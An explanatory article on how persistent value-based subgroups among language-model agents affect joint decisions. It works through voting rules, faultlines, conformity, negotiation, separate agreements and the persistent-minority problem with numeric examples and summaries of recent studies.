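# How persistent value-based subgroups in multi-agent systems affect joint decisions over time

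## Values, subgroups and repeated decisions

A multi-agent system is a set of software agents that act in a shared setting and affect one another's results. Many of these systems now run on language models, and in some the agents make joint decisions by exchanging messages, taking positions and settling on one course of action. When the agents have different values, the group may divide along the same line in one decision after another. Knowledge of these divisions comes partly from experiments with language models and partly from older work on voting, opinion change and human teams.

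Seven language-model agents might divide a project budget every Monday, with four instructed to put speed first and three to put caution first. A *language-model agent* is a language model that acts, sends messages or votes under its own instructions and, often, with its own memory, so all seven could run on the same model and still count as separate agents. Each agent has a *value profile*, the weights it gives to different values when it ranks options.

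Suppose that one Monday the seven agents must choose between launching immediately and testing for another month. They all agree that the launch scores 9 out of 10 for speed and 3 for caution, while further testing scores 4 for speed and 8 for caution. An agent that weights speed at 0.7 and caution at 0.3 gives the launch 7.2 (0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 3) and further testing 5.2. An agent with the opposite weights gives the launch 4.8 and further testing 6.8. The group therefore contains two *value-based subgroups*, sets of agents whose value profiles are closer to each other than to those of the other agents. Because these subgroups rank the main options in opposite order, the group also has an *opposed split*.

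What the seven decide depends on their *decision rule*, the procedure that turns individual positions into one joint decision. A majority vote approves the launch, four to three. Averaging suits sums of money. If the four want to spend 70 of every 100 on fast delivery and the three want to spend 30, the mean is about 53. A unanimity rule produces no decision until all seven agree. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) describes an experiment that requires unanimity. Agents book meetings for professors and students, and a run succeeds only if every agent agrees on the times.

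Next Monday the same four agents may face the same three. A subgroup that keeps largely the same members over several decisions is a *persistent subgroup*. Even if the agents' memories start empty each week, the split returns as long as their instructions stay fixed, because the inputs are the same. *Carry-over* is any effect of one decision on agents' positions or behaviour in the next. A cautious agent that stops objecting after losing three votes in a row shows carry-over, and so does one that objects more strongly. Wiping the agents' memories would remove carry-over through memory but would not remove the split.

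### Disagreement about values and about facts

A vote of four to three can also arise among agents with identical values, and evidence can then resolve the disagreement. Suppose all seven weight speed and caution equally, but four believe the launch deserves a 6 for caution and three believe it deserves a 1. The four then score the launch at 7.5 overall and the three score it at 5, while all seven score the tests at 6. If a trial run shows that the correct caution score is 2, everyone's overall score for the launch becomes 5.5, and all seven choose the tests.

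In the original case the agents already agreed on every score, so a report confirming those scores would change no votes. New evidence could still settle a particular disagreement by changing a score. If the launch turned out to deserve a 6 for caution, the cautious agents would prefer it, 6.9 to 6.8. But their weights would stay the same, so the next risky proposal could divide the group again. The voting record alone does not distinguish these situations; someone has to give the agents the same evidence and see whether they still split.

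Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) make a related distinction in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* between miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, and conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate. They note that private information can contribute to either. A budget group that remains split into subgroups with opposed values is at risk of conflict even when its members share every document.

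### Diversity, crosscutting differences and faultlines

Agents can hold different values without splitting into opposed subgroups. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) describes four agents that must deliver medical aid after an earthquake. One represents a humanitarian organisation and prefers to distribute aid according to need. Two represent national governments, each of which wants its own citizens served first, and the last represents a logistics firm that wants low costs. All four aim to deliver aid effectively. Their preferences differ but do not divide them into two blocks, and which agents side together may change with the question being decided.

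Even when a group divides in two on each value, the same agents may not be together each time. Suppose the agents in the Monday meetings also disagree on a second issue, with some valuing low cost and others valuing keeping the work in-house. In both arrangements below, four agents put speed first and three put caution first, while on the second issue four put low cost first and three put in-house work first.

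| Arrangement | Speed, low cost | Speed, in-house | Caution, low cost | Caution, in-house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences line up | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Differences cross | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

There are twelve ways to pair a speed agent with a caution agent. None of these pairs agree on cost when the differences line up, but six do when the differences cross. An agent that loses an argument about speed to a colleague may then need that colleague's vote on cost. Differences that divide the group differently on each value, so that no single two-way split fits them all, are called *crosscutting differences*.

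Organisational researchers call the lined-up pattern a faultline. Lau and Murnighan introduced the term in 1998 for human work groups, with demographic traits such as age or sex in mind. *The consequences of nationality and educational faultlines for project teams* restates their claim that coinciding traits may form a strong faultline and divide a team into salient subgroups, whereas crosscutting traits form a weak one. Two teams can have the same amount of difference on each trait but faultlines of different strength. Researchers measure faultline strength as the share of all differences in a group that its best two-way split explains.

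Bahargam, Golshan and colleagues (2018), in *A Team-Formation Algorithm for Faultline Minimization*, use "faultline" for divisions on several attributes and report "separation" as the name for a division on one. By that definition, the original seven agents, who differ only on speed versus caution, do not yet have a faultline. The paper also shows that an attribute can divide a team into subgroups only if some members match on it and others differ. In its example, two workers come from India and one from China, all three are men, and each studied a different subject. Only nationality could set two of them apart from the third, because all three match on sex and none match on field of study. Seven agents with seven unrelated value profiles would likewise have no faultline, because no two of them would match, though they might have other trouble deciding.

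A faultline is a potential division, and the subgroups on either side do not always come into conflict. Bahargam and colleagues point to research on what activates faultlines, and field studies of human organisations have had mixed results. *Why do faultlines matter?* (2007) suggests a mechanism by simulating team members who influence each other's opinions, are drawn to those who resemble them, dislike those who do not, and move away from the opinions of people they reject. The results matched Lau and Murnighan's main hypotheses, including weaker consensus under strong faultlines, even when traits and opinions were unconnected at the start. If language-model agents followed similar rules, which the simulation cannot establish, their opinions on the budget could come to divide along a shared trait that has no bearing on it.

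### Schwartz's basic values

Speed and caution are convenient labels for one example, but researchers need a common list of values to compare results across studies. Several experiments on language models take theirs from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory is about people. Schwartz (2022) describes values as desirable goals that motivate action and serve as standards for judging it. Each person ranks their values by importance, and the trade-off among competing values guides what they do. Schwartz distinguishes ten values and arranges them in a circle with two pairs of opposite poles.

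| Pole | Values | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation, partly hedonism | Independence and readiness for change |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Order, self-restriction, preserving the past |
| Self-enhancement | Power, achievement, partly hedonism | One's own interests, success and dominance |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism, benevolence | The welfare and interests of others |

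Openness to change opposes conservation, and self-enhancement opposes self-transcendence. A group can therefore split on one dimension and be thoroughly mixed on the other, which is the crosscutting pattern. In the budget case, caution is close to security. Speed has no exact counterpart; the closest values are stimulation and achievement, which belong to different poles.

Schwartz's account also gives a reason to expect value splits to recur, because values, unlike attitudes to a particular object, hold across situations. But values influence action only when the context makes them relevant, so a split over security might disappear in a week when every proposal is equally safe and return the week after. A few meetings without a visible split are therefore weak evidence that a subgroup has dissolved.

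One way to turn the theory into numbers, used in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), is to have a model rate whether advice to a user in a given scenario should encourage each of the ten values, stay neutral or discourage it. The ratings become +1, 0 and −1, giving a list of ten numbers. The list shows direction well but strength poorly, so an agent that cares slightly about security gets the same +1 as one that cares about little else. The study also compares these ratings with the values the model expresses in dialogue. This is a sensible check, because an agent may not vote as its questionnaire profile predicts.

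In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the ten values to alter a whole simulated community, which starts with 25 agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each day every agent chooses one of three factories to work at, takes an equal share of what that factory produces, and drops out of the community if it can no longer cover its daily consumption. The researchers prompted agents either to stress a chosen value or to disregard it, and varied the share of agents given this instruction from none to all. Their main measure was the average population over the run, relative to the starting number. This measure changed abruptly when about 25% of agents were told to disregard benevolence, and when about 75% were told to stress power. So the size at which a subgroup begins to matter may depend heavily on which value sets it apart. However, the agents take no joint vote, and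 those with the same instruction need not act together, so these percentages don't show how large a voting bloc must be to sway a vote.

### How agents come to have different values

Instructions are the most direct source. A developer can write a persona or a set of weights into an agent's prompt, as with the four fast and three cautious agents. *Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026) did this with embodied agents, which plan and carry out actions in an environment. Agents with different personas started from an identical state and behaved differently, in line with their assigned values. The study used a language model to score value gains, and the scores correlated strongly with human judgement over 20 comparisons, each repeated five times. These results don't establish whether an assigned value lasts through many rounds of discussion.

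Agents with the same instructions may still differ in their values because they run on different models. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI more than 300,000 requests, each written to force a choice between two legitimate values. They graded every answer from 0, strongly against a value, to 6, strongly for it. In over 220,000 cases at least one pair of models disagreed significantly, and in more than 70,000 most of the models diverged. Claude models tended to favour ethical responsibility, while OpenAI's models and Grok tended to favour efficiency. A budget group with four agents running on one company's models and three on another's could therefore split into subgroups with opposed values, even if no prompt called for it.

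That inference has two limits. The requests were designed to provoke disagreement, so the rate of disagreement doesn't show how often the models would disagree in ordinary work, and one of the compared models, Claude 4 Opus, did the grading. The company that made a model is also an unreliable guide to its values. The pattern was mixed on business effectiveness and social equity, and the researchers found thousands of sharp disagreements between Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet, which come from the same company.

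Agents also differ because they act for different users. An agent that serves its user faithfully brings that user's priorities into the group, and Hammond and colleagues stress that aligning each agent with its own principal does not prevent conflict when the principals' interests diverge. The aid agents in the earthquake case are in this position. Agents can also differ in both user and underlying model. In one configuration of the scheduling experiment, a single agent, typically the professor's, ran on Claude Opus 4.8 while the others ran on GPT-5.4. The two differences then line up, much as in a faultline, and it is hard to tell which one causes a disagreement.

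Agents that start out identical can come to hold different views as their memories diverge. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) notes that each agent in a team keeps its own local context and observes only part of what the team is doing. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions before and after they debated another model or read at length. After debates on moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5's stated positions had shifted by 54.7% and Claude 4 Sonnet's by 24.9%. Reading had a smaller effect in most models, though Grok 4 shifted by 27.2% on political questions after reading texts from the opposing side. In the budget group, an agent whose memory fills with accident reports could come to disagree with an initially identical agent that reads sales figures.

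The experiment tracked positions on particular questions, which are not quite the same as the weights behind them. In the debates, Claude 4 Sonnet's behaviour, measured by the tools it chose for a task, shifted by 40.0%, well above the change in its stated views. Asking the agent only for its views would therefore have underestimated how much it had changed.

### Conformity

An agent that changes its vote after a debate may have heard a good argument, or it may have noticed that it was outnumbered. *Conformity* here means changing a position because others hold a different one, not because of a new reason. In Schwartz's list, conformity is instead a value, which Macmillan's textbook table *Ten Cross-cultural Values, Ranked by Importance* defines as restraint of actions and impulses likely to upset or harm. An agent may rank that value last and still change its position whenever the majority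 disagrees with it.

When agents conform, a split between opposed subgroups can disappear from the record even though the agents' values haven't changed. Carichon and colleagues warn that excessive conformity could draw agents towards one dominant member's values, at the expense of what most members prefer. They base this prediction about language-model agents on studies of human groups, not on measurements of the agents themselves.

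Measuring conformity requires separating the effect of pressure from the effect of reasons, which ordinary conversation mixes. *BeliefShift* (2026), a benchmark for changes of opinion over time, includes a test of whether models can distinguish evidence-based revision from drift under conversational pressure. The persuasion trials by Geng and colleagues offer a rougher comparison, in which GPT-5's stated positions shifted by 72.7% when the other model relied on information and by 62.9% when it appealed to norms. Much of the shift seems not to have depended on an information-based strategy, although appeals to norms can also contain arguments. A cleaner test for the budget group would show a cautious agent the tally, four to two against it, without any messages, and ask it to vote again.

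## How an opposed split changes a single joint decision

Suppose the seven agents from the Monday meetings must choose what percentage of the next budget to spend on testing. The four speed agents each want 20 and the three cautious agents each want 80. In a second group, which has no subgroups, the seven agents want 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80. The two groups cover the same range and have similar averages, 45.7 and 50, but no agent in the split group wants a percentage between 20 and 80.

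Now let one agent in each group change its mind and ask for 80 instead of 20.

| | Split group, before | Split group, after | Spread group, before | Spread group, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' numbers | 20, 20, 20, 20, 80, 80, 80 | 20, 20, 20, 80, 80, 80, 80 | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 80 |
| Median | 20 | 80 | 50 | 60 |
| Mean | 45.7 | 54.3 | 50 | 58.6 |

The mean rises by 8.6 in both groups, because an agent with one-seventh of the weight has moved 60 points. The median rises by 10 in the spread group and by 60 in the split group.

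The median matters because majority voting selects it if every agent prefers numbers closer to its own. In the spread group, 50 beats any lower number with the votes of the agents that want 50, 60, 70 and 80, and it beats any higher number with the votes of the agent that wants 50 and the three that want less. In the split group, the four speed agents have enough votes to choose 20 over any alternative, so they do not need to compromise. A proposal of 50 would lose to 20 by four votes to three.

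An agent is *pivotal* if changing its position alone would change the result. Under majority rule, all four speed agents are pivotal and none of the cautious agents is, since a cautious agent that switched to 20 would only turn a four-to-three vote into five to two. In the spread group, any of the seven agents can shift the median, but by at most 10 points, because the median can move only as far as the next agent's number.

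A speed agent can change the group's decision without moving all the way to the other side's position. If it moves only to 45, that becomes the median, with three agents on either side. Any other number it picked between 20 and 80 would also have become the median. A single moderate agent can therefore produce a compromise in a split group, but the group's decision then depends on that agent's prompt, its model and random variation between runs.

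Language-model agents can change their answers for no good reason. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) gives a factual example in which three agents answered 17, 17 and 13. The majority for 17 was neither stable nor correct, and the paper attributes such shifting majorities to the agents' volatile reasoning. Volatility matters most when the vote is close. If each agent has an independent 5% chance of voting against the option its values support, a four-to-three majority loses about 16% of the time, compared with about 0.2% for a six-to-one majority.

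Averaging avoids these reversals, but in the split group it produces a number that no agent wants. The mean of 45.7 is about 26 points from what the speed agents want and 34 from what the cautious agents want. The distances for all seven agents add up to 206 points, against 180 if the group chose 20. But with 20, the three cautious agents bear the entire loss, and would bear it again in the next vote that split the group the same way. If a miss of 60 points is more than twice as bad as a miss of 30, the average may be the better choice. It is better when the distances are squared, with a total of 6,171 against 10,800 for choosing 20.

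Averaging also rewards exaggeration. A cautious agent that asks for 100 instead of 80 raises the mean by almost 3 points. If all seven agents exaggerate as far as they can, the mean becomes 42.9, close to where it started, but the requests no longer show what each agent wanted. With the median, a cautious agent gains nothing by asking for 100. If the speed agents all ask for 0, the result is 0, which is worse for them than 20.

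### Five votes out of seven

A group can protect its minority by keeping last quarter's percentage unless five agents, rather than four, vote to replace it. In the split group, if that percentage is from 20 to 80, a lower number gets at most four votes and a higher one at most three, so the percentage stays. The spread group is stuck only if the percentage is between 40 and 60. If both groups start at 75, the spread group can lower the percentage to 60 with the votes of the agents that want 20 to 60. The split group has to keep 75, although four of its members want 20.

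The five-vote rule changes which agents are pivotal. Any one cautious agent can break the deadlock by accepting 20, which supplies the fifth vote, but the deadlock remains if a speed agent defects. Anyone trying to change the outcome would therefore try to persuade the cautious agents under this rule and the speed agents under majority rule.

If there is no existing figure to fall back on, the result depends on how far each agent will compromise. When every agent accepts any number within 20 points of its own, five agents in the spread group accept 50, namely those that want 30 to 70. In the split group, no more than four agents accept any one number. At a tolerance of 30 points, all seven agents in both groups accept 50. Unanimity is equally hard to reach in both groups because it depends only on the two extremes. The split makes agreement harder under rules that need more than a simple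 majority but less than everyone. It also makes agreement more abrupt, because the highest number of acceptances in the split group jumps from four to seven as tolerance increases.

Deadlock is common among language-model agents even when they have no reason to disagree. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents random starting numbers between 0 and 50, and up to 50 rounds to settle on one. The agents had no stake in which number the group chose. A run stopped when two-thirds of the agents voted to stop, and it counted as valid agreement only if they all held the same number and it was one of the starting proposals.

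Only 41.6% of the 600 runs without hostile agents ended in valid agreement, and most failures were stalls. The rate was 46.6% in groups of 4 and 33.3% in groups of 16. Qwen3-14B reached valid agreement in 67.4% of runs, compared with 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-14B's rate was 75.4% when the prompt didn't mention possible saboteurs and 59.1% when it did, although there were no saboteurs in either case.

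The experiment provides a baseline for studying diversity of values and opposition, though it tests neither. If seven opposed agents run out of time, their values may not be the reason. A researcher would have to run the same model in the same group without those values to find out. Stronger models might stall less than these two small ones, so the baseline has to come from the models in use. The definition of success also matters. Under the experiment's definition, a settlement at 50 in the split group would count as a failure because no agent started there.

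Berdoz and colleagues also added agents instructed to prevent agreement. These agents caused more stalls but rarely led the others to an invalid number. Computer scientists have studied this problem for decades with agents that follow fixed rules. When every agent can communicate with every other, a procedure that guarantees agreement exists if and only if fewer than a third of the agents misbehave, so a group of seven can tolerate two. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that prompted language-model agents can fail to agree well within this limit.

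Even a perfect procedure of this kind wouldn't determine what the budget should be. The cautious agents are working properly and would readily agree on 80. The theorem addresses whether agents can reach the same answer despite sabotage, but not whose values that answer should reflect.

### Ranked ballots and approval votes

Another way to look for a compromise is to have each agent rank the options instead of choosing one. If the split group is given the options 20, 50 and 80, the speed agents rank them in that order and the cautious agents in reverse. With two points for a first place and one for a second, 20 gets 8 points, 50 gets 7 and 80 gets 6, so the compromise of 50 loses by one point.

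Approval voting, one of the protocols in *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026), lets each agent vote for as many options as it likes, and the option with the most votes wins. If every agent approves its top two, 50 wins with seven votes. If all four speed agents approve only 20, then 20 wins, but if only three do, it ties with 50. Approval voting therefore favours compromise unless the majority votes as a bloc, which a subgroup that has voted together many times is well placed to do.

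Some evidence suggests that better ballots help language-model agents, though not in this situation. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of software agents, describes an earlier project called GEDI that compared voting methods. Methods that always choose the option that beats every other in a head-to-head vote, if one exists, were more accurate than counting first choices, brought out more minority preferences and withstood corrupted agents better. However, the test included no strategic voting or adversarial blocs. In the split group, these methods would choose 20, as a plain majority vote does, because 20 wins both of its head-to-head contests four to three.

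### What value diversity contributes

Diversity can improve a decision before anyone votes by changing which options the group considers. A group whose members all care about the same thing might never deadlock, but it might also never think of testing. In *On the Dynamics of Multi-Agent LLM Communities Driven by Value Diversity*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) cite a well-known computational study in which a mixed group of problem-solvers found better solutions than a group of the best individual performers because it searched more widely. Their own experiment tests whether differences in values bring a similar benefit.

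The communities had 4, 10 or 30 agents, all running on the same Llama model. Each agent formed its values by reflecting on a story about an ethical dilemma. Some communities shared one of Schwartz's four broad orientations, such as conservation, while others mixed them, and control groups received no values. The agents chatted in pairs for 25 rounds, then each independently proposed two rules for a shared constitution.

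The mixed communities scored highest on a composite of conversational depth, rule quality and safety. Communities with a single orientation came next, with less novelty and more blind spots, and the control groups came last. Agents with assigned values also proposed more varied rules than the control groups did. In the control groups, nearly 90% of the rules were what the researchers call Rousseauian, meaning cooperative norms about inclusion and harmony. Among agents with assigned values, 80.3% were Rousseauian and 15.7% were Lockean, meaning rules about individual rights and fair procedure.

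This is decent evidence that value diversity widens the range of proposals, but much weaker evidence about how agents choose between them, because the agents commented on each other's rules but did not vote. Agents that valued power or security leaned towards rules about hierarchy and order, while those that valued benevolence or universalism preferred rules about inclusion. These preferences could have produced an opposed split if the community had needed a single rule on leadership, but a list of 60 proposals could include both kinds of rule.

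The abstract warns that "extreme heterogeneity induces instability", but the paper gives no figures for this, and its reported scores keep rising all the way to the fully balanced communities. Extreme heterogeneity is also not the same as opposition.

Agents with a single dominant value formed tight clusters with few links between them, whereas agents that combined two neighbouring values, such as achievement and power, had more contacts across clusters. Communities of these two-value agents also proposed 20–30% more high-quality rules. Two-value agents may play the same role in conversation as the agent that moved to 45, although the experiment didn't test whether they would help a divided community settle a dispute.

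The budgeting task in *Beyond Alignment* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a joint decision. The researchers assigned each of five agents a national culture and had it choose four public projects from a list of 13, which included security cameras, green energy, a religious heritage festival and mental health services. Each agent chose 20 times, giving 400 approvals for the group. The researchers compared the most and least diverse sets of five cultures, as measured by the agents' answers to the World Values Survey. The least diverse group concentrated its approvals on a few projects, while the most diverse group spread them over many more. The main test used Claude Opus 4.7, and two other models showed the same trend.

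The paper's abstract attributes the narrower choices to homogeneous values. Its discussion of the experiment more cautiously treats the comparison as descriptive, because the two groups also represented different cultures. The presence of particular cultures might explain the broader support, regardless of how diverse the group was overall.

The agents voted independently and never had to settle on a final budget, so support for many projects would not necessarily lead to funding for many. Suppose three of the five agents always approve projects A to D and the other two always approve E to H. Eight projects receive support, with 60 approvals each for A to D and 40 each for E to H. If the budget funds the four most popular projects, the three agents get their whole list and the two get nothing. Sharing the money in proportion to approvals would fund all eight. The benefit that the experiment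 appears to show therefore depends on how votes are turned into a budget, a step the experiment left out.

It is also hard to tell from a diversity score whether a group is split. Xu and colleagues use two such scores. Pairwise diversity is the average distance between all pairs of agents. In the example of seven agents choosing a number, it is 34.3 for the split group and 26.7 for the spread group, so the opposed split counts as more diverse. Structural diversity is the average length of the links in the shortest network that connects all the agents. Each group needs six links with a total length of 60, so both score 10. Someone who selected a group for high diversity on either measure could therefore choose two opposing camps without knowing it.

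The agents differed less from one another than people did. With five agents from five cultures, the most diverse group running on a single model scored 36.12 on pairwise diversity, against 44.07 for human survey answers from the same countries. Some of that score was noise, since random variation alone produced scores between 4.57 and 15.21, depending on the model, when all five agents had the same culture. Diversity fell further when agents saw one another's answers. The budgeting task therefore tests mild diversity among agents that do not interact.

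### Negotiation between opposed agents

Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) do test opposition in *Learning to Negotiate*. They wrote 25 pairs of conflicting aims, gave each of two agents one aim from a pair, and asked them to agree on how to handle a dilemma. In one pair, one agent avoids all risk and the other embraces high-risk, high-reward strategies, much like the caution and speed agents. The agents had at most seven turns, and a separate model judged whether they had settled on a concrete plan.

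As the researchers trained Qwen3-14B to negotiate, its agreement rate rose from about 92% to about 97%. The pair that had the most difficulty agreeing was an agent that wanted a perfectly orderly plan and one that wanted an element of chaos. They agreed in 82.5% of cases and needed 3.19 rounds on average. The easiest pair agreed in 98.4% of cases.

These rates are far above the 41.6% for agents with no stake in the result, but the tasks had little in common, so the gap is weak evidence against the idea that opposed values make agreement harder. The negotiators worked in pairs, and a judge could declare agreement while small details remained open, whereas the number task required every agent to hold the same value. The negotiators were also told to consider the other agent's aim. In training, a failed negotiation earned a reward of zero, so the model had a direct incentive to agree. The researchers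 note that their pairs were not maximally adversarial and that quick agreement can mean premature compromise.

Negotiation can also produce a new option, which a vote on a number cannot. In one dilemma, a therapist's client has confessed to a crime for which someone else is in prison. One agent had to protect confidentiality and the other had to seek justice for the prisoner. They agreed to guide the client towards confessing voluntarily, which neither agent's aim required. In the budget case, the seven agents might similarly agree to launch in one small region while testing continues elsewhere. That could satisfy both subgroups better than any percentage. The chance of finding such an option is probably the best argument for letting opposed agents talk before they vote.

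The new option may only postpone the conflict, though. If the client refuses to confess, the therapist again has to choose between silence and disclosure. If a small regional launch has mixed results, the group has to decide what to do next.

Two agents also differ from two subgroups. With one agent on each side, neither can outvote the other, so each has a veto. Under majority rule, the four speed agents don't face a veto, so they have no such reason to bargain. They would have one under the five-vote rule, but only if the fallback were bad enough for them. Fallbacks are rarely neutral. When Anantaprayoon and colleagues evaluated their model, one particular agent wrote the final answer even if the negotiation had failed. Making a joint decision that way would give that agent an advantage in every deadlock.

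### A separate agreement for each subgroup

If two subgroups want incompatible things, one response is to stop looking for a single agreement. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) proposes an algorithm that sorts agents into groups and finds one agreement for each group. The algorithm describes each agent by two sets of numbers, its scores for the options and its value weights, and uses confidence bounds to express how far the agent is willing to move on each set.

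1. Two agents form a link if their scores and their weights are both close enough. The stricter agent's bounds decide what counts as close.
2. Each agent moves its numbers towards those of its linked neighbours. At the same time it feels a pull back towards its own starting numbers, which is stronger for the values it cares about most.
3. The agents check their links again, drop neighbours that are now too far away and add any that have come within range.
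4. They repeat the process, with the pull towards the starting numbers fading over time, until all agents that remain connected hold the same numbers.

The pull in step 2 comes from a penalty equal to the squared distance from the starting number, divided by the square of one minus the value's weight. For an agent that weights speed at 0.7 and caution at 0.3, moving a speed score away from its starting number adds more than five times the penalty of moving a caution score equally far. Each group's final agreement is the one with the smallest total penalty for its members.

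In a simplified version with a single number, each of the seven agents has a bound of 25 points. In the split group, the speed agents link to each other and the cautious agents link to each other, but no link crosses the gap of 60 points. The group ends up with two agreements, at 20 and 80, and no agent has conceded anything. In the spread group, every agent has neighbours 10 and 20 points away, so links run through the whole group. The agents form more links as they move closer together, and all seven end up at 50.

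Two agents in the spread group have moved 30 points, one from 20 and the other from 80, even though their bounds were 25. This is a weakness, because the paper's definition of the problem requires the final agreement to lie within each member's bounds. The links depend on the distance between agents' current numbers, not on how far each agent has moved from its starting number, so a series of small concessions can take an agent past its bound.

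Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on survey data from people, starting with 876 participants in a consultation on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. The number of groups depended heavily on the bounds. The narrowest bounds produced 45 groups, many with only one person, and wider ones produced 8, 3 and 1. With eight groups, the proposal to make the municipality a sustainable energy provider for the whole country ranked first in one group and last in another. A second test used data from 36 European countries, which formed 11, 2 or 1 groups depending on the bounds. When there were two groups, one contained mostly Western countries and the other contained mostly Eastern ones, along with Italy and Portugal.

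Participants were closer to their own group's agreement than to a single agreement for everyone. This is an advantage for a municipality that can run different policies in different areas, as the researchers suggest. The method also partly produces this result, because smaller groups have less to reconcile, and a group of one has nothing to reconcile. Some groups had opposed preferences, but they never had to decide anything together.

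Whether the seven agents can use two agreements depends on what they are deciding. They could divide the budget into seven equal shares and let each subgroup spend its own. One subgroup would spend 20% of its four shares on testing, and the other would spend 80% of its three. Testing would still get 45.7% of the total budget, which is the mean, but each subgroup would have a part of the budget that it fully supports instead of one plan that nobody wanted.

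A decision to launch a product can't be divided this way. The speed agents can agree to launch and the cautious agents can agree to wait, but the company can't do both. The group then needs a decision rule to choose between the two. Majority voting would again pick the launch, while the five-vote rule would produce no decision.

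## Who wins and loses over a series of votes

Suppose the seven agents hold ten votes by simple majority, and the same four always favor speed while the same three always favor caution. The four win all ten votes and the three lose all ten, though each result looks ordinary on its own.

In a group without lasting sides, different agents would lose from vote to vote. Suppose each of seven agents takes a side on each issue by an independent coin toss. An agent loses when at least four of the other six take the opposite side. Of the 64 equally likely ways those six can vote, exactly four oppose the agent in 15, five in 6, and all six in 1, so the chance of losing is 22/64, or about 34%. The chance of losing ten times in a row is 0.34375 to the tenth power, about 2 in 100,000. The chance that the same three agents are the only losers in all ten votes is less than one in a billion billion.

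Ten straight losses are strong evidence that the agents' positions are linked, but the link could come from a mistaken belief shared by one side rather than from a shared value.

Most groups fall between these extremes. Suppose five of the ten votes are about speed against caution and five are about low cost against in-house work. If the two differences line up, the same three agents still lose all ten. In the crosscutting arrangement described earlier, two agents win all ten votes, four win five each, and one agent, which wants both caution and in-house work, still loses all ten. Crosscutting differences here reduce the number of agents that lose every vote from three to one.

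### Does a permanent loser have a complaint?

The three cautious agents face what political philosophers call the problem of the persistent minority. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, Thomas Christiano (2011) defines a persistent minority as a sizable group that never or almost never gets its way in votes. He writes that a society with a persistent minority usually consists of separate groups that share few preferences, one of which can always win without compromising.

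Christiano's argument starts from what he calls public equality. People disagree about justice, so they need a way of settling disputes that everyone can see treats them as equals. Democracy normally does this by giving each person an equal say. Members of a persistent minority can vote but, in effect, cannot influence law and policy. A say is supposed to help people correct for others' bias, feel at home in their society and be recognized as equals, and members of a persistent minority lose these benefits much as people without a vote would. Christiano concludes that the existence of a persistent minority violates public equality and weakens the authority of the assembly that outvotes it.

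The majority need not be malicious. *The Limits of Democratic Authority* (Ten, 2011) describes what Christiano calls the pure problem of persistent minorities, in which the majority sincerely follows its own view of what is just. Christiano proposes giving the minority partial autonomy or strong rights to be consulted. He does not recommend abandoning democracy, since rule by an even smaller group is unlikely to protect anyone better. In the budget group, the separate shares described earlier would be a form of partial autonomy.

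Defenders of majority rule can answer that every agent has one vote and that each result satisfies as many agents as possible. They can add that if four agents are entitled to outvote three this Monday, having also won last Monday doesn't remove that entitlement. Ten argues that members of a persistent minority still take part on equal terms and lose because of how interests happen to cluster, which may be an accident. Other vulnerable groups may suffer worse injustices. But Ten leaves open whether majority rule should stay. Several procedures might treat people as equals, and he would choose among them partly by how well they prevent grave injustices, including those against persistent minorities.

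Much of this dispute depends on whether equality means having the same vote or having some real influence. A common formal measure of voting power assumes the coin tosses described above, which give each of the seven agents the same 31% chance of casting the deciding vote, because the other six split evenly in 20 of 64 cases. If the split is fixed, only the speed agents can cast the deciding vote. In *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021), Abizadeh accepts that strict majority rule serves equality under a set of formal conditions, but argues that this case for majority rule rests on a mistaken view of power and cannot explain the inequality that persistent minorities face.

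Christiano's argument is about people, and a language model prompted to favour caution may have no interest in feeling at home anywhere. The argument applies more clearly when the agents act for different people. If each cautious agent represents a client, three clients lose every week. If one company runs all seven agents, perhaps nobody is wronged, but the company has a practical problem, because the votes of the three agents it added to guard against haste never change a decision.

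### Storable votes

Letting agents save votes for the issues they care about most can give a minority some influence. Alessandra Casella (2005) proposed this in *Storable votes* for committees that meet regularly, with the European Union in mind. Each member receives one vote per meeting and may cast or save it. A member that abstains at the first meeting can cast up to two votes at the second, or up to three at the third if it abstains again. The option with the most votes wins, so a member that uses saved votes has more influence on the current decision but less on later ones.

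Casella analyzes a case with two members and two meetings. In one version, a member's preference is equally likely to have any strength from 0 to 1, and the members are equally likely to agree or disagree. Under ordinary voting, with a coin toss to settle disagreements, each member gets its way 75% of the time. With storable votes, each member does best by casting its first vote if its preference has a strength of at least 0.5 and saving it otherwise. At the first meeting, a member then gets its way 87.5% of the time when its preference is strong and 62.5% when it is weak. The expected benefit over both meetings rises by 12.5%, because members win more often when winning matters more to them.

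Her proof that storable votes improve welfare covers only two-member committees. Counterexamples exist for larger committees, although her analysis suggests that the gains should still hold if the committee is big enough, the series is long enough or preferences are not too polarised. Her model gives each member a new preference at every meeting, independent of the other members' preferences, so it contains no persistent subgroups.

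*Minorities and Storable Votes* (Casella, Palfrey and Riezman, 2005) studies how a minority fares when voters can save votes for later decisions. The minority can win occasionally by concentrating its votes, but the majority can usually outvote it, so the minority wins only when its own preferences are strong and the majority's are weak. Letting voters save votes either slightly reduces the group's total benefit or increases it. Experiments matched these predictions.

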